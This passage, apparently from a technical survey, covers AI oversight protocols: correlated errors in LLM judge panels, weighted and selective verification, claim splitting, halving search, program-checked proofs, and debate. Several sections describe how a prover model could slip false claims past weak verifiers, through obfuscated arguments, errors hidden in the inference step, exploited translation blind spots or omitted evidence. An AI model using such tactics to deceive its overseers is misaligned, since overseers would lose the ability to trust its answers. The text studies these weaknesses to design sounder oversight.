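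The effective number describes how much the average vote fluctuates, but how often the majority is right also depends on how the errors cluster. Yang and colleagues use a model in which each case has its own probability of a correct verdict, and the correlation determines how widely these probabilities vary. The table shows the model's results for verifiers that are each right 70% of the time.

| Votes | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, *r* = 0.4 |
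|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 72% |
| 5 | 84% | 73% |
| 11 | 92% | 74% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% |

Yang and colleagues compared such predictions with real juries of language models. Majority voting did not reliably improve the verdicts, and they attribute this to dependence between the votes.

At the extreme, every verifier has the same blind spot. Suppose one case in ten contains a trick that all of them miss, and they make no other mistakes. Each verifier is wrong 10% of the time, and so is the panel, however many members it has and whether it decides by majority or unanimity. Measuring each verifier's error rate separately would not reveal the problem, because verifiers whose mistakes are independent could also have error rates of 10%. Finding it would require comparing the verifiers' mistakes on the same labelled cases.

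A partial blind spot is nearly as harmful. Suppose each verifier again has a total error rate of 10%, but they all fail together on 5% of cases and err independently on the rest. A majority of eleven is then wrong 5% of the time, compared with 0.03% if all their errors were independent.

A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, applies the shared blind spot to prover-estimator debate, a protocol whose guarantee assumes independent evidence for each sub-claim. The post presents the blind spot as the worst case for a given correlation, but other patterns can be worse. Take a very large panel with an error rate of 10% per verifier and *r* = 0.4. Slightly more than half of the verifiers might be wrong on 18% of the cases, and only about 1% of them on the rest. The majority would then be wrong nearly twice as often as a single verifier. In general,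 if *p* is the error rate of each verifier and is below one half, the majority of a very large panel is wrong with probability at most

*rp*(1 − *p*) / (*rp*(1 − *p*) + (½ − *p*)²).

This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average. With *p* = 0.1, the bound is 18% for *r* = 0.4 and 0.6% for *r* = 0.01.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

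Measured correlations are far above 0.01. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither, and the reference answer was the most common of 100 human labels. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more similar models could not raise the total above about 2.6.

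The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, against an expected 0.02% if errors were independent. On three other tests the best single model beat the panel, although picking it in advance would require labelled data.

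Hard pairs that everyone tends to fail on seem to explain only a small part of the shortfall. When Kohli used disagreement among the human labellers to measure difficulty, it explained 7%, or 14% with a finer measure. The correlation was also high (0.44) on a test of preferences between two answers, where the reference answers were less open to dispute. Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Pairs of models from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the three most similar pairs all combined different families. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

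Even a single verifier can miss a prover's error by making the same one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

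These percentages matter because a verifier is likely to accept the prover's wrong answer if it would have chosen that answer itself. They are not values of *r*, because two verifiers that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always give the same verdict. Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge and lowered the scores of stronger ones, because the judge marked right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

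In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If two such models match on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway from 82% to 100%. The researchers refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by including each model's confidence.

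They then had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes that were more alike. The study doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher marks, because that would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability. The results are still a reason for caution about the deliberation results on GPQA Diamond, where every prover and its verifier came from the same company.

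Some apparent shared errors may come from ambiguous questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that a model called Decider had confidently got wrong. The three models made the same mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. But human raters had been unanimous in only 17 of the cases, including all 12 medical ones. In the other 67, the models may have chosen a reading that some of the raters shared.

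When most verifiers wrongly accept the same claims, a majority vote can make accepted claims less likely to be true. Suppose each verifier has a 75% chance of accepting each claim in the same 40% of false claims, and always rejects the rest. One verifier accepts 30% of false claims, as in the table of voting rules, but a majority of three accepts 34%, compared with 22% if their errors were independent. If each verifier independently accepts any true claim 90% of the time, the majority accepts 97% of them. With equal numbers of true and false claims, going from one verifier to three lowers the share of accepted claims that are true from 75% to 74%. A very large panel would lower it to 71%.

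*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives that extra votes lower that share exactly when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In the example, they multiply false acceptances by 1.125 and true ones by 1.08. Real judges met this condition on a set of 500 competition math problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. They did not meet it on GPQA, so a developer has to measure the effect for each kind of question.

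### Giving better verifiers more weight

A simple majority vote gives good and poor verifiers the same influence. If their error rates are known and their errors are independent, it is better to weight each verdict by how much it changes the odds that the claim is true. Suppose a good verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, while two poor verifiers each accept 60% of true claims and 50% of false ones. The good verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, and each poor verifier's rejection multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If the odds start even, the good verifier accepts and both poor ones reject, the odds become 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.92 to 1 in favour of the claim, although a majority vote would reject it.

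*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system built on this principle that combines 33 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Some are language models prompted to judge answers, and others are *reward models*, which are trained to score answers. The best verifiers picked correct answers up to 37.5 percentage points more often than the worst, so weighting them all equally would waste much of what the good ones contribute.

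Weaver estimates the weights with very few labels. It turns each score into a vote for or against an answer, drops the least useful verifiers, and measures how often each remaining pair agrees. If two verifiers make independent errors, any agreement beyond chance comes from their votes both depending on whether the answer is right. With enough pairs, Weaver can therefore calculate each verifier's accuracy from the rates of agreement. It gets the overall share of right answers from labels for about 1% of the questions, often only five to ten.

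In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and each method picked one of them. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Equal weights for ten leading reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| A perfect verifier | 81.0% | 91.9% |

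A set of weak verifiers can be much more useful than any simple vote among them. But choosing the best of 100 answers is easier in one respect than deciding whether to accept a particular one, because Weaver only has to rank a right answer first. It has to pick an answer even when all 100 are wrong, so the test does not measure how often it would accept a wrong answer presented alone.

Weights helped much less in Kohli's test, where the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. This is probably because the nine judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, so equal weights were already close to the best ones. Shared errors also undermine the method Weaver uses to estimate accuracy, because two verifiers with the same bias often agree, and that agreement can inflate their estimated accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each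 extra verifier helped less than the last, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples.

Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computing, so the researchers trained one small model, with 400 million parameters, to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy on held-out questions from the same test. They report that it cut the computing per GPQA question from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations), which is a 97% saving, although they give the figure as 99.97% in their summary.

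### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger check

Disagreement within a panel can also show which cases need a better checker. In Kohli's main test, the nine models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 pairs, and those pairs contained about 251 of the majority's 280 errors. Sending all 681 pairs to a checker that is always right would leave 29 errors, all in cases where all nine models agreed on a wrong answer. It would also require using the better checker in about two-thirds of all cases.

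Kiyani and colleagues work out which answers should go to a strong check, such as inspection by an expert. Their weak verifier gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The system rejects answers with low scores, accepts those with high scores, and sends the rest to the strong check. They prove that this two-threshold rule is the best possible if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right.

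The thresholds follow from the costs. As before, accepting an answer that is right with probability *q* has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*, and rejecting it has one of *qR*, where *L* is the loss from relying on a wrong answer and *R* the loss from throwing away a right one. If a strong check that makes no mistakes costs *S*, it is the cheapest choice when *q* lies between

*S*/*R* and 1 − *S*/*L*.

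If *S* is 1, *R* is 5 and *L* is 20, the system should reject answers below 20%, accept those above 95%, and check everything in between. If the rejection threshold is higher than the acceptance threshold, the strong check is never worth using.

To save strong checks, a weak verifier's scores have to be *sharp*, meaning close to 0 or 1 most of the time, as well as calibrated. If 70% of all answers are right, for example, a verifier that gives every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

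Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm, *Selective Strong Verification*, that does not assume the scores are calibrated or the mix of questions is fixed, since neither may hold in practice. The developer sets a target for each error rate, and the algorithm adjusts the thresholds as results come in from the strong check. It also sends a small random share of the confident accepts and rejects for checking. Without these audits, a weak verifier could keep giving high scores to wrong answers without anyone finding out.

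With a target of 5% for false acceptance, the algorithm adjusts the upper threshold whenever the strong check finds a wrong answer. It raises the threshold if the answer scored above it, and lowers it by one-nineteenth as much if the answer scored below. These adjustments balance when 5% of wrong answers score above the threshold. If the algorithm audits one accepted answer in ten, it counts each audited answer ten times to account for those that weren't checked.

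The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, including one that depends on earlier verdicts. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the false acceptance rate exceeds its target by no more than

(1 + 2*η*/*u*) / (*ηN*) + √(2 ln(4/*δ*) / (*Nu*)) + ln(4/*δ*) / (3*Nu*).

Here *N* is the number of wrong answers so far, *u* the smallest audit probability, and *η* the step size for moving the thresholds. A matching formula covers false rejections. The allowance is large at first. With *u* = 0.1, *η* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.05, a target of 5% guarantees a false acceptance rate of at most 40% after 1,000 wrong answers and 8% after 100,000. In tests with targets of 5%, both error rates ended much closer to the targets, between 4.3% and 5.4%.

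In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time, and DeepSeek-Chat scored each move. The strong check was a program that had the solution. The table shows results for different targets, each applied to both kinds of error.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Targets of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
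| Targets of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Targets of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Targets of 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 1%, the system used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The saving was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems tested. Checking every answer to these problems gave 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 strong checks per problem, while the system reached 60% with 2. The weak verifier's scores also separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly on these problems. Right answers averaged 0.64 and wrong ones 0.26, compared with 0.90 and 0.33 on easy problems.

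An expert would probably do worse than the strong checks in these experiments. The strong check for mathematics also had the answer key, because GPT-4o compared the final answer with the reference. The guarantee covers only agreement with the strong check, so any mistakes an expert made would add to the errors it allows. DeepSeek-Chat was also not weaker than GPT-4o-mini, so the tests do not establish how much a weak verifier would save when it scores a stronger prover's answers.

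The guarantee also covers only the average over all questions. If geometry problems produced 5% of all wrong answers, the system could accept every wrong geometry answer and still meet a 5% target. Audits would find some of these mistakes, but the algorithm would respond by moving the threshold for every subject. Kiyani and colleagues propose thresholds that depend on the question and answer as well as the score, but leave the more complex calibration this requires to future work.

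## Splitting an answer into smaller checks

Unlike adding votes or using a stronger checker, having the verifier judge an answer one sub-claim at a time can make the question itself easier. In debate and prover-verifier questioning, the prover splits up the problem, so the verifier doesn't need to know how.

One drawback of splitting an answer into smaller checks is that each added check is another chance to reject a true answer. Suppose a single check of the whole answer wrongly rejects 10% of true answers. If the verifier instead makes eleven independent checks and rejects the answer after any one objection, each check can wrongly reject at most 0.95% of true sub-claims to match that 10% rate. In *Hard2Verify*, gpt-oss-120B rejected 5% of correct steps. At that rate, eleven checks would accept only 57% of true answers.

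The other cost is an additional judgement that is easy to forget. Someone has to check that the sub-claims together imply the answer.

### True sub-claims with a false conclusion

Suppose the 120 pupils on the school trip form four classes of 30, and the prover claims that every class can travel together on one coach. It gives three sub-claims:

1. 130 people travel.
2. The three coaches have 150 seats in total.
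3. Each coach has 50 seats, which is enough for a class of 30.

All three sub-claims are true, but the conclusion is false. Two classes need 60 seats, so no coach can carry two of them, and with three coaches the fourth class has to split up. A verifier that checks only the sub-claims will accept the conclusion, however carefully it works. To catch the mistake, it must also check whether the conclusion follows from them, which is most of what makes the original problem hard. A prover that chooses its own sub-claims can therefore keep each one simple and true and leave the error in the step from them to the conclusion. A critic could at least point to that step, which is not possible with every wrong argument.

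People miss such gaps too. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested *factored evaluation*, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. About half of these claims were true. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against each step. The judges had not read the review. Some estimated how likely a sub-claim was, given its quotations, and others estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming all its sub-claims were true. The method accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

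Judges who saw only the main claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims. Factored evaluation did better, accepting 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. But the researchers picked the best cut-offs after seeing the results, and with other cut-offs only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Accuracy was 69% for arguments with sub-claims and 65% for arguments that went straight from quotations to the main claim, a difference too small to count as evidence for splitting.

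The researchers read nine false claims that the method had accepted under one setting. In eight of them, the judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement distributed around the world despite China's ban on the film. The sub-claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no single quotation showed that something was missing.

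### Several small checks or one large one

Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small checks can meet error targets that one check of the whole claim misses, if both have the same total effort. Their analysis uses the same three numbers as before: the minimum probability *a* of an adequate reply, the minimum probability *c* that the verifier carries out the check correctly, and the maximum probability *q* that a false claim passes a correct check. Splitting mainly affects *c*, for which they assume the formula

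*c* = *f* × exp(−*ℓ*/*r*).

Here *ℓ* is the *load* of the check, the amount of material the reviewer has to read and keep in mind. The factor *f* is at most 1 and rises with effort and expertise, and *r* rises with expertise. A smaller check has a lower load, which raises *c*, but it gets only a share of the total effort, which can lower *f*.

Suppose the highest acceptable probability is *δ* for accepting a false claim and *γ* for rejecting a true one. If all *n* checks must pass and have the same *a*, *c* and *q*, a false claim gets through with probability at most (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))ⁿ, and a true one with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. Setting these equal to *δ* and 1 − *γ* and solving for *c* gives the reliability that each check needs. It is the larger of

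(1 − *δ*^(1/*n*)) / (1 − *q*) and (1 − *γ*)^(1/*n*) / *a*.

The first expression falls as *n* grows because each passed check adds evidence, while the second rises because a true claim must pass every round. If some honest replies are inadequate, the second expression eventually exceeds 1, and no verifier can meet it. The same two expressions apply to a check of the whole claim, with *n* = 1. Small checks have the advantage when their *c* is high enough to meet their requirement but the whole check's *c* is too low to meet its own.

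In the matrix example, the prover claims that multiplying two 20-by-20 tables of numbers gives a third. The reviewer can either multiply the tables in full or run five of Freivalds's random checks, each of which catches a false claim with probability at least one half. The targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

| | Five random checks | One full multiplication |
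|---|---|---|
| Reliability needed for each check | 98.9% | 95% |
| Reliability from the formula | 99.1% to 99.2% | 93.8% |
| False claim accepted, at most | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| True claim accepted, at least | 91.1% | 93.8% |

The five checks meet both targets, while the full multiplication misses the first. A correct multiplication would expose any error, but the reviewer might make a mistake, and in the worst case every such mistake leads the reviewer to accept a false claim. With five checks, a false claim is accepted only if it passes all five. However, the five checks give a weaker guarantee for true claims. Most of that loss comes from the prover's replies, which are assumed to be adequate with 99% probability in each round, while the full multiplication needs no replies.

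This result depends on loads that Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They set the load of the full multiplication at 0.20 and the load of each small check between 0.010 and 0.014, so the five checks together have less than a third of the full multiplication's load. The number of arithmetic operations falls much less, from 15,600 to 11,700. The next table shows how the guarantees change under three other assumptions. The first assumption is from Zhang and colleagues, and the guarantees for the other two are calculated with the same formula.

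| Assumptions | Five checks: false accepted / true accepted | Full multiplication: false accepted / true accepted |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 3.3% / 91.1% | 6.2% / 93.8% |
| Half the load for the full multiplication | 3.3% / 91.1% | 3.4% / 96.6% |
| Twice the load for each small check | 3.3% / 89.5% | 6.2% / 93.8% |
| Half the total effort | 3.6% / 81.4% | 6.2% / 93.8% |

Halving the load of the full multiplication reverses the finding. The full multiplication then meets both targets and guarantees that the reviewer accepts more true claims than the five checks do. Reducing its load from 0.20 to 0.157 would be enough to meet the targets. The five checks miss the target for true claims if their load is doubled or the total effort is halved. Halving the effort has this effect because a fifth of the original total is just enough for *f* to reach 0.995, its limit in the example. Splitting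 the effort five ways therefore does not lower *f* unless the total is smaller than the original.

The formula therefore shows what a developer would have to measure, but not whether splitting helps a language model. It also compares guarantees rather than actual error rates, so a review may meet a target even when the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Claim splitting in fact-checking

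Fact-checking researchers have tested splitting directly on language models. Splitting can help because a verdict on a whole claim can hide a false part. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes three-part claims in which strong evidence for two parts can outweigh the contradiction of the third, so that the verifier accepts the whole claim. In one medical example, the decisive part was the direction of a change in a type of nerve cell, and the verifier judged it correctly once it was checked separately.

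How the system combines the verdicts matters as much as how it splits the answer. *CREDENCE* describes two rules. The first follows the majority of the sub-claim verdicts, so it would accept a claim with one false part out of three. The second rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts any sub-claim, leaves it undecided if any sub-claim lacks evidence, and accepts it only if the evidence supports every sub-claim.

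Splitting helps in some tests but not in others. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four facts each made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four. It had mixed results for smaller models trained for fact-checking. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports a gain of 31.6% from splitting claims involving numbers, although some errors came from splitting a claim too finely or not finely enough. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made verdicts worse. Some questions concerned side issues, and the model's reasoning drifted towards them. The questions also added little because the model was already sampling several lines of reasoning for each claim, which covered its different aspects.

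One explanation for the disagreement is that splitting a claim into parts does not automatically match each part with its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 399 rumours that had spread on Twitter during breaking news. A language model split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that supported or contradicted each one. Qwen3-14B then judged the rumours. Splitting significantly improved its verdicts when each sub-claim came with its own sentences. When every sub-claim came with the same full set of evidence, splitting gave no improvement and often made the verdicts worse, both on these rumours and on two other collections of claims.

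This fits the idea of load, because a verifier that has to search all the articles again for every sub-claim has more work than before, while one that receives the right two sentences has much less. But people selected those sentences by hand, and in some tests the model also received their verdict on each sub-claim, which a verifier in real use would not have. If the prover selects the evidence instead, it may leave out the sentence that contradicts its claim.

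Akhter and colleagues also found that when verdicts on sub-claims were unreliable, a model that left doubtful sub-claims undecided damaged the final verdict much less than one that gave confident wrong answers. A protocol that forces the verifier to accept or reject every sub-claim loses this protection.

### Searching for the mistake by halves

The five matrix checks don't depend on each other's results, so the reviewer could run them in any order. In a halving search, each question depends on the previous answer. The verifier decides which half of a long record contains the mistake, then splits that half and decides again, until one step is left.

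*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared halving with two other methods on 126 failed runs by groups of AI agents. People had marked the decisive mistake in each run. One method had the model read the whole record at once and name the step where the mistake happened. The other had it read the record one step at a time and check after each whether the mistake had already happened. The table shows how often ten models found the marked step. Picking a step at random succeeded 11.9% of the time.

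| Model | Whole record | Step by step | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 39.7% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 38.1% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.5% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| Gemini | 35.7% | 34.1% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.9% | 25.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.6% | 23.0% | 15.9% |
| Mistral Small | 13.5% | 19.0% | 21.4% |
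| Nova Micro | 12.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Halving beat reading the whole record only for the two weakest models, and it tied for two others. Qwen3-32B fell from 34.9% to 12.7% with halving, which is hardly better than picking at random. Only the losses for Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B have 95% intervals that exclude zero, so the other differences could be due to chance.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to halving, because the models saw up to 1,500 characters of each step when they read the whole record but only 900 when they halved it. Some of the loss may therefore come from missing text. Zhao and colleagues tested the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 only on whole records, where the models found the step in 45% to 50% of runs.

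A halving search finds the faulty step only if the verifier answers every question correctly. Once it picks the wrong half, the faulty step is no longer among the candidates, and correct answers to later questions can't bring it back. The runs in *CatchBench* had about nine steps on average, so a search took three or four questions. If each answer is right 80% of the time, three questions find the step 51% of the time. Three random guesses would find it 12.5% of the time, close to what Qwen3-32B achieved. A search through 1,024 steps takes ten questions, and even answers that are right 90% of the time would find the faulty step in only 35% of such searches.

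The first question is also a large one. To decide which half of a record contains the decisive mistake, the verifier has to understand the whole record, which is what splitting was supposed to avoid.

Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the 35% to 75%, but only if the errors were independent, and one model's errors on repeated judgements usually aren't. Checking the final step by itself, and going back if nothing is wrong with it, is a precaution that takes less computation.

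Debate avoids most of this problem because the opponent, also a strong model, chooses which half to pursue. The weak verifier judges only the step left at the end, so it has one chance to make a mistake instead of ten. This works for calculations with definite intermediate values, but the record of an agent's work often has no such value at its midpoint for the two sides to dispute.

### Sub-claims that a program can check

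A program can take over a check completely if the sub-claim has an exact form. It doesn't tire, and no wording of the reply can persuade it. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, built Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 tasks in which an AI agent has to prove a true claim to a program. The tasks fall into three groups:

- In 36 tasks, the agent submits one piece of evidence that the program can check directly, much as a multiplication confirms the factors of a number.
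- In 40 tasks, the agent has to answer a series of questions, some of which the program chooses at random.
- In 24 tasks, the agent works with established tools. These are Lean, the program verifier Dafny, and DRAT, a format for proving that a set of logical conditions has no solution.

In one task with questions, the agent must prove that two graphs differ in structure. The program secretly picks one of the graphs, relabels its points at random, and asks which graph it started from. As in the coin game with squares, a capable agent can always answer correctly if the claim is true, but can only guess if it is false. A false claim would survive 23 rounds with probability 1/2²³, or about one in 8.4 million. Shu and colleagues require every task to be at least this unlikely to accept a false claim, and to fail an agent that does everything right no more than once in ten billion attempts.

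A language model acting as verifier can't give guarantees like these, but such guarantees move the difficulty to the prover. Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 62 of the 100 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41. On the 40 tasks with questions, Sol completed an average of 21 and Terra 9. Since every claim was true, each failure was a false rejection.

Many of these failures had little to do with the underlying problem. In one set of results that Shu and colleagues examined, Sol failed 16 of the tasks with questions and Terra failed 31. Sol made mistakes in following the protocol or using the tools in 7 of its failures, and Terra in 18. Sol had found the right method in 8 of the tasks it failed, and Terra in 7. A program that rejects every badly formatted reply is sound, but a developer who treats its rejections as evidence that the answers are wrong would discard many correct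 ones.

A program also checks only the formal statement, which may differ from what the user meant. Suppose someone translates "every class can travel together on one coach" into "no class has more people than a coach has seats". A program can correctly prove the second statement for the school trip even though the first is false. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a formal object does not show that it represents the original claim, and that checking a quotation against its source does not show that the source is right. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* found such translation errors even in sets of mathematical statements that researchers use to test models.

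The weak verifier therefore still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the claim. If it overlooks 40% of bad translations, a prover that writes the translation could get a false claim accepted 40% of the time, even though the program never makes an error. A prover that knows which mismatches the verifier overlooks could succeed more often. The organiser in the conference example avoids this problem by listing the requirements before the dialogue begins, which is only possible if the organiser can write a complete list without the prover's help.

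## Wrong arguments in which no single error can be found

In debate, the opponent helps a weak verifier by pointing to the step that is wrong. This fails if the opponent can detect that a conclusion is false but can't find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A prover supports a false conclusion with many plausible sub-claims, and neither the opponent nor the verifier can identify which of them is false. The prover may not be able to identify it either.

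Factoring gives a simple example. A fast test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. The test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. A prover that claims the number is prime can divide the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 100 sub-claims is false. If an opponent could always identify the false one, even as the prover kept splitting that range further, it could factor the number.

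Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would make a debate fail. The honest side could explain to the verifier that factors are very hard to find, so failing to find one in a given range is no evidence that none exists. But in debates between people, they encountered arguments that were harder to discredit.

### Debates about physics problems

The debaters argued about physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a short test of attention and critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong, so they probably couldn't have solved the debate problems alone. In each round, the debaters stated claims and objections. The next round dealt with only one disputed claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

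As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they studied. The only apparent way to find the flaw in such an argument was to look at every statement. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so their debates don't show how often the tactic would succeed.

The correct arguments were long too. One contained about 30 statements before the debater had written out half of it. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single statement, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

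One proposed explanation for the problem is that experts often know an answer through concepts and instincts built up over many similar problems. An argument that a layperson can follow can't use these shortcuts. It may be so long, and so unlike the expert's own reasoning, that the expert can't see where it goes wrong.

In formal logic, a prover can build an obfuscated argument for any false claim. Take the wrong answer from the school trip, that each family owes £11. The prover picks a statement that nobody can settle, such as "the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is even", and makes two sub-claims:

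1. The digit is even.
2. If the digit is even, each family owes £11.

If the digit is odd, the first sub-claim is false. If it is even, the second is false, because the families owe £10. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false, so the second sub-claim is true when the digit is odd. Exactly one of the two is false, and nobody knows which. The prover can split each of them in a similar way using another unsettled statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 sub-claims, and still only one is false.

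A verifier would notice that π has nothing to do with a school trip, so in an ordinary argument the prover would choose relevant sub-claims that are probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. After repeating this many times, the prover is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

### A hundred sub-claims, each 99% likely to be true

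Suppose an argument is correct only if all 100 of its sub-claims are true, and each is 99% likely to be true, independently of the others. Anyone who checks a single sub-claim has good reason to accept it, so each one passes inspection. But the probability that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Now suppose the opponent must name one false step to win, and the verifier always judges that step correctly. The opponent can't tell which steps are false, so it has to guess. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such arguments.

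| | Opponent names a false step | Opponent names a true step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sub-claims true | 0 | 366 | 366 |
| At least one sub-claim false | 10 | 624 | 634 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The prover wins 990 debates, and in 624 of them its argument contains a false step. A more accurate verifier would not change these results, because this one already judges every named step correctly. If these verdicts were used as training rewards, a prover with a flawed argument would win 98% of the time, and an opponent that rightly doubted it would almost always lose.

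Letting the opponent win just by stating that there must be a mistake somewhere is no better, because a dishonest opponent could then defeat every long argument, including the sound ones. Whether the argument is flawed or sound, the verifier sees a complicated argument, a prover who trusts it and an opponent who doubts it but can't point to an error.

The 37% figure assumes that the sub-claims are independent. If one shared mistake would make all 100 false together, they are all true 99% of the time. If exactly one of the 100 is always false, as in the argument about prime numbers, each can still be 99% likely to be true, but they are never all true. So the probabilities of the separate sub-claims don't determine how far to trust the conclusion.

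Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can justify trust in an argument only if the argument is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless it has many flaws. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument, so it can't be used for arguments that are too long to write out.

### Giving probabilities instead of naming the error

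*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which the opponent, called the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the mistake. The paper compares the estimator to a programmer reviewing code that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure that the code contains bugs without knowing where they are.

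The main theorem of the 2025 version contained an error, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, corrected. The corrected protocol works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
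3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false sub-claims. This also fixes a probability for each single sub-claim.
4. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability it considers wrong, and the protocol returns to step 2 with that sub-claim as the new claim.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the prover states whether the last probability is too low, too high or about right, and the verifier judges the last sub-claim directly. The evidence for it comes from a copy of the prover that has not seen the debate.

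The third step matters because probabilities for single sub-claims don't determine how likely the conclusion is. When an estimator gives each of 100 sub-claims a 99% probability, the conclusion is 37% likely if the sub-claims are independent, but impossible if exactly one of them is false.

### Which arguments are stable

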